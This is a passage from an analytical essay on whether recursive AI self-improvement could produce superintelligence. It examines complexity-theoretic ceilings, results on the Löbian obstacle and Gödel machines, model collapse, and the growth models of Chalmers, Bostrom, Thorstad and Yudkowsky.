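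The task that matters most for the recursive argument is building AI. Nobody knows what the best possible performance at this task would be, unlike in noughts and crosses. It may be a little like forecasting the weather, since researchers often cannot tell how well a new training method will work until they try it. If so, the limit is likely to be the need for experiments.

### Hard problems as a ceiling

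Computer scientists have a theory of which problems are hard, and sceptics have used it to argue for a low ceiling. The argument usually concerns problems in the class NP, whose solutions a computer can check quickly once somebody has found them. A standard example is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each involving three variables. The argument goes like this:

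1. To design a better AI system, a designer must search an enormous number of possible designs.
2. This search is at least as hard as 3-SAT.
3. The time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.
4. So each improvement needs many times as much computing power as the last, and progress soon stalls.

Many computer scientists accepted a precise form of line 3, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest cases with n variables, where c is a fixed number above 0. If c were 0.4, a computer a million times more powerful could handle only 50 more variables in the same time, so on this view a huge increase in resources produces a tiny increase in ability.

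Line 2 was always doubtful. Finding the best possible design may be as hard as 3-SAT, but the recursive argument needs only a *better* design at each step. The theory also concerns the hardest cases, and engineers often meet much easier ones. Practical programs solve 3-SAT problems with millions of variables. People also face the same hard cases as machines, as with McDermott's timetables.

The evidence for line 3 is also weaker than its wide acceptance suggests. Beame notes in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (2024) that after more than 50 years of effort, the best algorithms barely improve on brute force. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch discusses several such beliefs in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He lists as one reason for holding them that many researchers have tried and failed to find fast algorithms, but says this is not mathematical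 evidence.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation that an internal Claude model discovered. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains OpenAI's result. The algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for any constant c > 0, it falls below cn once n is large enough.

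The result removes a presumed barrier but does not make AI more capable. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, while the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the methods that practical programs already use. The algorithm also gives nothing new for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Many results that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported by it, but some of their conclusions may still be true.

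The refutation does more to weaken the reasoning behind the low ceiling. People believed that 3-SAT was exponentially hard partly because clever people had failed for decades to find a faster method. Their failure is evidence about what people can do, but poor evidence about what a more capable system could do. In this case, AI found what people had missed.

Whether P equals NP is an open question. If it does, a computer can efficiently find solutions to every NP problem, not just check them. Fortnow wrote in 2009 that learning would then become easy, because a computer could find the smallest program that fits the data. cplxphil (2009) quotes this passage in a newsgroup post, *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem*. But an algorithm counts as efficient here if its number of steps is bounded by any fixed power of the input size, n. An algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps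 would need about 10³⁰ steps when n is 2, so a proof that P = NP might have no practical use. A proof that P ≠ NP would not set a low limit on intelligence, since it would not rule out finding approximate solutions or solving easy cases.

AI has achieved much of what researchers once expected only from P = NP. In 2009, Fortnow listed near-perfect vision and translation among the things P = NP would make possible. In 2022 he still thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, but less than five years later it was finding proofs itself. By November 2026 he struggled to name a practical problem, apart from breaking codes, that still needed P = NP.

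### A floor under matrix multiplication

The other result sets a permanent lower limit on the computation a task requires. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and neural networks use most of their computing power to multiply matrices. The method taught in school for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. For more than fifty years, mathematicians looked for the lowest possible exponent, and many suspected that it was 2.

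Gasarch recounts how the search for a lower matrix multiplication exponent ended in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Google DeepMind lowered the exponent to about 2.371 in August 2026, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, or 9/4, in October. Shpilka (2026) worked out OpenAI's method explicitly in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is the lowest exponent possible. This ends the hope of multiplying matrices almost as fast as a computer can write them down, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

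This is a strict ceiling, because no future system, however intelligent, will find a general method that uses ordinary arithmetic and has a lower exponent. A ceiling can also be quite close to the best human work. In this case, people had already brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and AI could lower it only to 2.25.

This minimum number of steps for multiplying matrices does not set an upper limit on AI, because the proof covers only exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. A neural network can use approximate products or matrices that are mostly zeros, and its designers can choose a network that multiplies fewer matrices. Existing AI is also far from the minimum. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n³ is a trillion steps and n^2.25 is a billion, but the exponents leave out constant factors, which may be large enough to cancel this thousandfold difference at that size.

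## Can a system design a successor more capable than itself?

Machines usually produce objects simpler than themselves, as a lathe does when it cuts screws. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. He concluded that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build ever more complex ones. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) looks for a similar threshold in AI.

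Merely producing a more capable program is easy in principle. A short program that writes out every possible program, in order of length, will eventually write out a superintelligent one, if any exists. The method is useless in practice because there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits alone, and nothing identifies the right one. But it shows that no general law prevents a simple system from producing a more capable one. The formal results that people cite against recursive self-improvement therefore concern other questions, such as what a designer can know about its successor and where the information for an improvement comes from.

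Such a result could support any of three conclusions:

- No chain of ever better systems can go on for ever.
- No chain can get far without new data or some other information from outside.
- No chain can be long enough to take AI far beyond people.

Only the last would defeat the argument for superintelligence. If 49 generations are enough, as in the earlier example of 10% gains, it does not matter whether a millionth generation is possible. Developers can also supply new data.

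### Alexander's ordinals

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, argues that a designer must be more intelligent than any machine it fully understands. The argument uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. The smallest ordinal greater than every whole number is ω (omega), which is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually much larger ordinals. A sequence of ordinals can increase forever, but a decreasing sequence must end. For example, the first step down from ω must land on a whole number, and if that number is 1,000, at most 1,000 steps remain.

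Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. If everything a program prints stands for an ordinal, the program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of those. For example, a program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, one that prints the program for 1 stands for 2, and one that prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω.

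In this model, an agent is a machine that runs forever in isolation, listing everything it knows, all of which is true. Its intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it recognises a program. Alexander chose this measure because writing programs for ever larger ordinals takes creativity and an ability to generalise.

As a small example, suppose that agent B recognises only the programs for 0, 1 and 2, so its intelligence is 3. Agent A knows B's code and knows that B is truthful. Then:

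1. A can write a program, Q, that runs B and prints every program that B recognises as standing for an ordinal.
2. Because B is truthful, everything Q prints does stand for an ordinal.
3. So Q stands for the smallest ordinal greater than 0, 1 and 2, which is 3.
4. A can work all this out, so A recognises a program for 3, and its intelligence is at least 4.

The same steps work however much B knows. For example, if B recognises programs for all the whole numbers, Q stands for ω and A's intelligence is at least ω + 1. B cannot use these steps to exceed its own intelligence, because no agent of this kind can know both its own code and that it is truthful.

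If each system designs the next, knows the next system's code and knows that it is truthful, then each system has a lower ordinal rank than its designer. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the chain must end. Alexander concludes that sufficiently advanced AI need not lead to an intelligence explosion, though the result may not rule one out.

The chain must end, but this does not undermine the argument for superintelligence, because a chain that starts at ω can have any finite length, including 49 generations. A more serious problem would arise if every successor were less intelligent than its designer. But this matters only if Alexander's ranking reflects the ability to design AI, and there is little reason to think it does. The ranking depends on what an agent could prove in unlimited time, so making an agent a million times faster would not change its rank. A short program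 that lists every consequence of the standard axioms of set theory would rank very high, even though it could not design so much as a simple object like a chair.

Real designers also lack the knowledge that the theorem requires. A company has its model's code and some test results, but it does not know that every mathematical statement the model will ever make is true. Today's models make mistakes, so they are not truthful agents in Alexander's sense.

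A machine can also learn things after its designer has finished it. Alexander replies that, before comparing the two, we could tell the designer everything the machine has observed. But this would show only that a better-informed designer outranks the machine, not that the actual designer does.

Alexander points out another loophole. Two systems could each write half the code of a third and keep their halves secret from each other. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem would not prevent the third system from outranking both.

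### The Löbian obstacle

Alexander's theorem also implies that a designer cannot know both the code and the truthfulness of a machine that ranks as high as itself. Researchers who wanted to prove that self-improving AI would remain trustworthy ran into a similar problem.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers an AI system that acts only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. Before building a successor that follows the same rule, the system must prove that whatever the successor proves is true, because it does not know what the successor will do and so cannot check each action in advance. If both reason from the same axioms, the system has to prove that its own axioms never lead to a falsehood.

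Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that no consistent system can prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy. The theorem states that a system that can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that 0 = 1. A system that could prove all its own proofs trustworthy could prove that if 0 = 1 is provable in the system, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1, so its axioms would be contradictory.

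This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. The system could avoid it by giving its successor weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Researchers would prefer a *tiling agent*, defined on LessWrong as an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself in a repeating pattern.

The obstacle arises because the system requires proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) keeps the logical approach. It shows that the obstacle arises in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and offers two logics that avoid it.

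AI companies test a model and release it if the results are good enough, without requiring proof. The Löbian obstacle therefore makes it hard to guarantee that self-improvement is safe, but it does not prevent self-improvement. It could become a defeater if AI systems refused to build successors that they could not verify, much as Salib expects some systems to do.

### Gödel machines

A self-improving system can insist on proof and still make progress. Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, designed one that contains a problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function, which measures how well it is doing. It then improves itself as follows:

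1. The searcher works systematically through possible proofs about possible rewrites of the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.
3. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which can change any part of the code, including the searcher.
4. The rewritten machine carries on.

Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal because the machine must first prove that waiting for a different rewrite would not be better. This guarantee depends on the machine's axioms describing the world correctly.

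Suppose a Gödel machine tests whether a number is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller number. A rewrite could stop at the square root, because any number that is not prime has a divisor no larger than its square root. For a number near a million, this cuts the work from about a million divisions to about a thousand. The proof that this rewrite works is short and does not require proving that all the machine's reasoning is sound. So the machine can make many improvements without meeting the Löbian obstacle. Replacing the searcher is harder, because the machine may have to prove that it can trust the rewrites the new searcher will approve.

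*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that a system that accepts only provable improvements will miss infinitely many real ones. For example, some programs never halt, but the system's axioms cannot prove that they don't, so the system may be unable to prove that replacing such a program is an improvement. The system may still find a great many improvements, just as a list of the even numbers leaves out infinitely many numbers but never ends.

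The practical difficulty is more serious, because nobody knows how to write axioms from which a machine could prove that a new way of training neural networks will work. Developers use tests instead. Zhang and colleagues point out that even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code and is named after Schmidhuber's design, relies on external benchmarks rather than proofs.

### Can tests identify improvements?

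Moser and colleagues also study systems with an automatic gate, a program that accepts or rejects each proposed change. They prove that if a gate always reaches a decision, it cannot both accept every real improvement and reject every other change.

Suppose a good program is one that prints 1 and halts, and the current program is bad. For any gate, there is a candidate program that runs the gate on the candidate's own code, then prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a bad program or rejects a good one.

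The proof requires the gate to be right about every possible program, however long the program runs, but real tests have time limits. If the gate gives each candidate an hour, a candidate that has to run the whole gate first cannot finish in time, so it fails. Moser and colleagues show that with a time limit and a finite list of candidates, a gate can find an improvement, as measured by the test, whenever the list contains one.

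The test can still mislead. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each change then makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another. After one change, the measured score is 1 and the true score is 9. After five changes, both scores are 5. Every change has passed the gate, yet the program has lost half its abilities. Retesting it occasionally with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

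Developers therefore have good reason to distrust a long series of approved changes. But the theorems do not show that real improvements are rare or that good tests cannot find them, and Moser and colleagues state that self-improvement remains possible.

### Problems that no program can solve

Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that a system cannot escape this limit by improving itself. A single fixed program could simulate the whole process, however often the system rewrites its code, including the code that does the rewriting. A fixed program with the same outside sources of information could therefore already have solved any problem that the system learns to solve.

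Unlike Alexander's theorem, this one applies to real AI, which runs on ordinary computers. But it allows unlimited computing time, so it does not limit intelligence in any useful sense. A problem counts as solvable even if solving it takes a trillion years, so a very slow and simple program can be on the same level as a superintelligence. Lu gives the example of a system that stores more and more answers to a problem it can already solve slowly. The range of questions it can answer quickly grows without limit, but the system never leaves its original level. Lu states that the theorem places no ceiling on practical improvement.

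*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) reports a similar argument by the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann. He arranged minds in an infinite hierarchy of computational power and argued that machines at the human level were unlikely to rise above it. But he expected future machines to be much faster and more reliable than people at solving the problems people can solve. Designing AI is one of those problems, so his argument still allows a lot of recursive self-improvement.

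### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that AI can keep improving itself only above an introspection threshold, where it can simulate its own workings and use the results to decide what to change. Below the threshold, they expect errors to accumulate and progress to stall.

Their main supporting theorem is that a system that can deliberately rewrite any part of its own code must contain a complete description of itself and some means of reading that description. In the proof, the system makes an edit that changes nothing. The result is the system's whole code, so it must be able to write that code out. A finite program cannot contain an exact copy of itself as one of its parts, so it must store a description in another form and expand it when needed. Programs called quines, which print their own code, show that this is possible.

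The theorem assumes that nobody gives the system its code. But a company can let a model read the code that trained it and even its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Zhang and colleagues accept that such a system needs no internal description, but they do not count its self-improvement as autonomous. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense does not have to be autonomous.

The theorem also shows what a system needs to fully control its own code, but a system can improve with less. Evolution produced human intelligence even though no organism worked out how to change its own genes.

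Zhang and colleagues review studies of language models and conclude that they have only "quasi-introspection". For example, models can often judge whether they know an answer, but their attempts to correct themselves tend to stop helping after a few rounds. Such weaknesses may slow AI research, but models that have them already help to build their successors, so at least the early part of a chain does not require complete introspection. The claim that a longer chain requires it is still a conjecture.

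### Improvement without new data

A system cannot learn new facts about the world merely by rewriting itself. This is the strongest part of Benthall's argument that self-modification alone does little for a system that predicts with Bayes's theorem. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test is positive for 90% of people who have it and 9% of those who do not. Out of 10,000 people, 90 with the disease and 891 without it will test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 90/981, or about 9%, chance of having the disease. A system cannot justify a different answer from the same information, however it rewrites itself.

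But real systems have to approximate on harder problems, as one of Benthall's readers objected. If a problem involves 100 yes-or-no facts that may all depend on each other, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer checking 10¹⁸ per second would need about 40,000 years to get through them. Self-modification therefore makes little difference only if the software is already close to the best possible for its hardware and data.

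Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reach a similar conclusion about AI that trains on its own output. Suppose that a model answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and that its successor learns only to imitate it. The average penalty in training is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where Q is the old model's distribution of answers and R is the new model's. H(Q) depends only on the old model, so training cannot reduce it. D(Q‖R) measures how far the new model differs from the old one, and it is zero only when they are the same. With unlimited data, the best possible successor also answers A 70% of the time, whether or not A is correct.

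With limited data, imitation makes things worse because the models lose variety. The chance that two random answers from the first model differ is 42%. If each generation learns from only 100 answers by the previous one and copies their proportions exactly, this chance falls by an average of 1% of its current value per generation. After 100 generations, it averages about 15%. This loss of variety is one form of what researchers call model collapse.

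Outside data can prevent this, and the amount needed may be small. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that trains on a mixture of outside data and its own output in each round, and they ignore sampling errors. If 10% of the mixture comes from outside in every round, the model's difference from the outside data falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. The outside share can even shrink towards zero. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the difference remains after 99 rounds. But with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the difference never falls below half its original size. It disappears only if the sum of the shares grows without limit (or if one round uses outside data alone).

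A model that only imitates outside data will at best match it, so one that imitates human writing needs something else to surpass people, which could be a way to tell good answers from bad ones. If a model can prove a difficult theorem in only one attempt out of 100, it can make 1,000 attempts, use a proof checker to find the ten or so that work, and train on those. It has then improved without new human writing. Zenil and colleagues count proof checkers, the rules of a game, measurements of a program's speed and scientific experiments as sources of outside correction.

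The paper concludes that a singularity is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", which means building and testing explicit models such as programs, equations and causal theories. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because any neural network that does this counts, and the paper says that developers of frontier systems such as Fable and Astra have already adopted such methods.

Most current research does not fit the assumption that there is no outside correction. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed outside standard. Improvements are strongest where formal checkers can verify the results and weakest where a model relies only on its own judgement. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback,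 and that trying to can make their answers worse.

A chain of improvements is therefore likely to go furthest in work that a computer can check. Choosing which problems to study is harder to check, and Chen and colleagues describe it as the bottleneck that still keeps people involved.

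## Does greater intelligence bring a proportionate gain in the ability to build AI?

Even with good tests and fresh data, a chain of AI systems will make little progress if each system is barely better than the last at building the next one. The proportionality thesis rules this out. It states that if one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, its best design will be at least 10% more intelligent than the other's. Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in his argument.

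A ceiling on intelligence would limit only systems that came near it, but diminishing returns or a weak connection between intelligence and the ability to design AI could stop the series of increasingly intelligent systems at any level.

### Turing and the average person

Chalmers's direct argument for the thesis is only two sentences long. He expects a 10% increase in intelligence-related abilities to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, making the next generation considerably more than 10% better. He also observes that fairly small differences in people's design abilities seem to make large differences to what they can design, giving the example of Turing, who could design a computer when an average person could design nothing of importance.

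Thorstad regards the remark about breakthroughs as a restatement of the thesis, which leaves the comparison with Turing as the thesis's only support. He objects that the comparison covers a single moment in the history of computing, which was unusually favourable because nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. A sceptic can accept that returns were high in Turing's day and still expect them to fall over a long series of improvements.

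Thorstad also objects that the comparison confuses intelligence with design ability. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems, so intelligence alone cannot explain differences in design ability. Chalmers could restate the example in terms of design ability alone, as his formal version allows. Thorstad replies that the example would still fail, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was small.

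Both objections are good. A defender could now find a better example, since today's AI systems do much of the work of building AI, but that example would still cover only one part of a long series.

How much a better system helps its builders also depends on how much of their work it does. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates this with Google. Suppose engineers make Google's search engine 10% faster to use, and Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so they make the next improvement only about 1.0005 times as fast. The gain in their ability to improve the search engine is a two-hundredth of the gain in the search engine itself. If an AI system did most of a laboratory's research, improving it would bring a much closer to proportionate gain in the laboratory's ability to build AI.

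Chalmers adds that speed and numbers could partly make up for poor returns. In his reply to critics, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. But such a being would not show that the proportionality thesis is true, because it could design more intelligent systems faster than its creators without being any better at it.

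### How quickly do returns diminish?

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. In his example, a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase, then a 2.5% increase, and so on. A series that started at 100 would reach 110, 115.5 and 118.4, and would level off at about 121. Other series with diminishing returns go much further:

| Gain in each generation | Where the series leads |
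|---|---|
| 10%, 9.8%, 9.6%, …, each 2% smaller than the last | Levels off at about 130 times its starting level, and passes 100 times after 144 generations |
| 10%, 9.7%, 9.4%, …, each 3% smaller than the last | Levels off at about 26 times its starting level |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, …, each half the last | Levels off at 1.21 times its starting level |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, …, or 10% divided by the generation's number | Grows without limit, but takes 622 generations to double |

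The last two series both begin with gains of 10% and 5%, but only one has a limit. The other is of no practical use because it would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to reach 100 times its starting level.

The first two series are harder to tell apart. By the fifth generation, the gain is 9.2% in one and 8.9% in the other, a difference that no existing measure of intelligence could detect. If superintelligence begins at 100 times the human level, the first series reaches it and the second stops about a quarter of the way there. Evidence that returns diminish therefore can't settle whether self-improvement leads to superintelligence unless it also shows how quickly they diminish.

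### Bostrom's model

These series count generations but leave out how long each one takes. Bostrom (2014) instead treats growth in intelligence as continuous in *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*. In his model, the rate of growth is optimization power (design effort) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence).

Recalcitrance can fall as well as rise. Bostrom gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, in which the corners and edges are easy, the next pieces are harder, and the last ones are easy again because few places remain.

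In Bostrom's simplest case, an AI system does all the work of improving itself, so its optimization power equals its intelligence, I. Recalcitrance is a constant, k. Then:

1. The equation is dI/dt = I/k.
2. Dividing both sides by I shows that intelligence grows at a constant proportional rate, 1/k.
3. Integrating gives I = A × e^(t/k), where A is the system's intelligence at time 0.

This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of k × ln 2. If k is 26 months, for example, intelligence doubles about every 18 months.

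Bostrom's other case produces much faster growth. In it, outside researchers apply a constant optimization power, c, and the system's capacity, I, doubles every 18 months. Bostrom considers this rate roughly in line with better software combined with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Here it falls as 1/I, so dI/dt = c/(1/I) = cI.

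When the system contributes its own intelligence to the work, total optimization power becomes c + I, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I) × I. An 18-month doubling time makes c equal to ln 2/18 per month. If we now measure intelligence in multiples of c, the equation is:

dI/dt = (ln 2/18) × I × (1 + I)

Intelligence is 1 at the crossover, the point where the system contributes as much as all the outside researchers. Starting the clock there, the solution is:

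I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

Intelligence doubles when I = 2. The left side is then 2/3, so 2^(t/18) = 4/3 and t is about 7.5 months. Setting I = 1,000 gives 17.97 months. At 18 months the right side reaches 1, which the left side can only approach as I goes to infinity. Bostrom's book gives 7.5, 17.9 and 18 months, so this equation matches his model.

This kind of growth, which becomes infinite at a finite time, is called hyperbolic. It arises because the system puts in more and more effort while each unit of effort achieves more. Bostrom presents both cases only as illustrations. He expects physical limits to end such growth and says nobody yet knows the true shape of the recalcitrance curve.

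The result depends heavily on that shape. Suppose that an AI system does all the research and at first improves at a rate of 10% a year, with its initial intelligence counted as 1:

| How recalcitrance changes | Equation | Years to reach 100 times the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = 0.1 × I² | 9.9 |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = 0.1 × I | 46 |
| Rises as √I | dI/dt = 0.1 × √I | 180 |
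| Rises as I | dI/dt = 0.1 | 990 |

If recalcitrance rises only with the square root of intelligence, superintelligence still takes 180 years, so a critic who wants to rule out its arrival within decades does not need a rise as steep as the one in the last row.

### Is recalcitrance likely to be low?

Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be low when AI is near the human level. If the first human-level AI is a brain emulation, programmers may find many easy ways to improve it. Developers could also buy more computers, and a system that had just learned to read with understanding could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. Or finding a single missing insight might take AI from below the human level to far above it.

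Thorstad accepts that emulations, hardware and data could all improve, but sees no reason to think the improvements would last long enough to produce superintelligence. He thinks anyone who appeals to a single missing insight is restating the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* argues that a system able to read very fast would probably have read most of the internet before it reached the human level, so it could not then improve rapidly by reading it. This is roughly what happened with language models. Developers trained them on much of the internet while they were still weak, and today's models cannot make the same gain again.

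### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI could sustain the growth that an intelligence explosion requires:

1. **Extraordinary claims:** Sustained, accelerating growth over several factors of ten would be extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. **Harder ideas:** Research is like fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. For example, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research in the United States fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.
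3. **Bottlenecks:** One slow component can hold back a whole process.
4. **Physical constraints:** Growth runs into shortages and the laws of physics. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
5. **Slow gains in intelligence:** Intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, so rapid progress in chips does not imply rapid progress in intelligence.

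He also warns against extending a curve too far. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion.

These reasons count more against Bostrom than against Chalmers. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that there will be a period of accelerating growth, and he thinks exponential growth is often too slow to qualify as an explosion. He calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years. Chalmers needs growth to continue but not to become hyperbolic, and a twenty-year rise would easily satisfy his amplification premise, which allows decades.

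The physical constraints also matter less than the example of transistors suggests, since other kinds of computer and better software could still bring progress. Whether intelligence grows more slowly than computing power depends on how one measures intelligence.

### Did Bostrom misread Moore's law?

Bostrom's hyperbolic case requires capacity to have doubled regularly while optimization power stayed constant. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, since economists estimate that sustaining Moore's law took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He adds that doubling the number of transistors does not double intelligence, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising rather than falling.

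Thorstad is right that effort increased, but that alone is not enough to establish his conclusion. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit, whereas the economists measured the effort needed for one more doubling. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the number of transistors on a chip measures intelligence. That number doubled every two years, so it rose about 3-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the number added each year rose by the same factor. Effort rose only 18-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000.

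On these figures, recalcitrance falls roughly as 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I. If the system then did the research itself, growth would still be faster than exponential. Yudkowsky (2013) makes a related observation in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Intel's research investment rose exponentially but the computing power of its chips rose faster.

Thorstad's case therefore depends on his claim that transistors do not measure intelligence. If intelligence rose by a constant amount each year, an 18-fold rise in effort would mean an 18-fold rise in recalcitrance. Moore's law would then not support hyperbolic or even exponential growth.

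### Explosive growth with diminishing returns

Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth, including those by Tom Davidson and David Roodman, already allow for ideas becoming harder to find. A simplified example shows how growth can still be explosive under that assumption.

Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If a fixed group of people does the research and the first doubling takes 12 months, later ones take 18 months, 27 months and so on, so progress slows, as Thorstad expects.

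Now suppose AI does all the research, and AI twice as capable does research twice as fast. Each doubling still needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, but takes 1.5/2, or 0.75, times as long. The doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, which add up to 48 months. In the model, capability passes every finite level within four years, even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

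Progress speeds up if each doubling of capability needs less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it needs more. If each doubling needs exactly twice as much, every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential. This is Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance, since going from 2 to 4 takes twice as many units of improvement as going from 1 to 2. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, progress slows even when AI does all the research.

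Thorstad replies that replacing people with AI will not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problem and not in the researcher. This is true and consistent with the example, since the difficulty rises at the same rate whoever does the research. But when AI does the research, the workforce grows with each success, which does not happen when people design better drugs or crops.

The model leaves out bottlenecks. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and one-tenth can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Suppose a tenth of the original research time goes on experiments that no AI can speed up, and the time needed for these experiments also grows by half with each doubling. The doublings now take about 12, 9.9, 8.8 and 8.6 months, then start to lengthen, and the tenth doubling takes nearly four years.

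The bottleneck prevents capability from becoming infinite but still allows large gains. With the bottleneck, the first seven doublings, which raise capability 128-fold, take a little over six years instead of about three and a half. Thorstad's arithmetic shows only that a single bottleneck would slow an intelligence explosion, though he writes in his summary that one would be enough to halt it. How much the slowdown matters depends on when it begins.

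### Yudkowsky on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky says the central question is about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a system can improve itself with the intelligence it gained from earlier self-improvement.

Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first self-sustaining reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. In a nuclear explosion, k may be about 2.3. In his analogy, a k below 1 for AI gives an "intelligence fizzle", a k slightly above 1 gives steady growth like that of the world economy, and a much higher k gives an explosion.

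The total gain can still be large even when k is below 1. If each gain leads to another k times as large, the total is 1/(1 − k) times the first gain. That is twice the first gain when k is 0.5, as in Chalmers's halving series, and 100 times when k is 0.99.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. If each improvement in our ancestors' brains had been ten times as hard as the last, evolution should have taken about ten times as long to produce it. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

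The growth of the brain is also evidence against sharply diminishing benefits from additional thinking. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though a larger brain needs more energy. If the benefits had diminished sharply, natural selection would have favored smaller brains as brains became more efficient, because smaller brains use less energy. Brains grew instead, so greater efficiency must have made a large brain more worthwhile.

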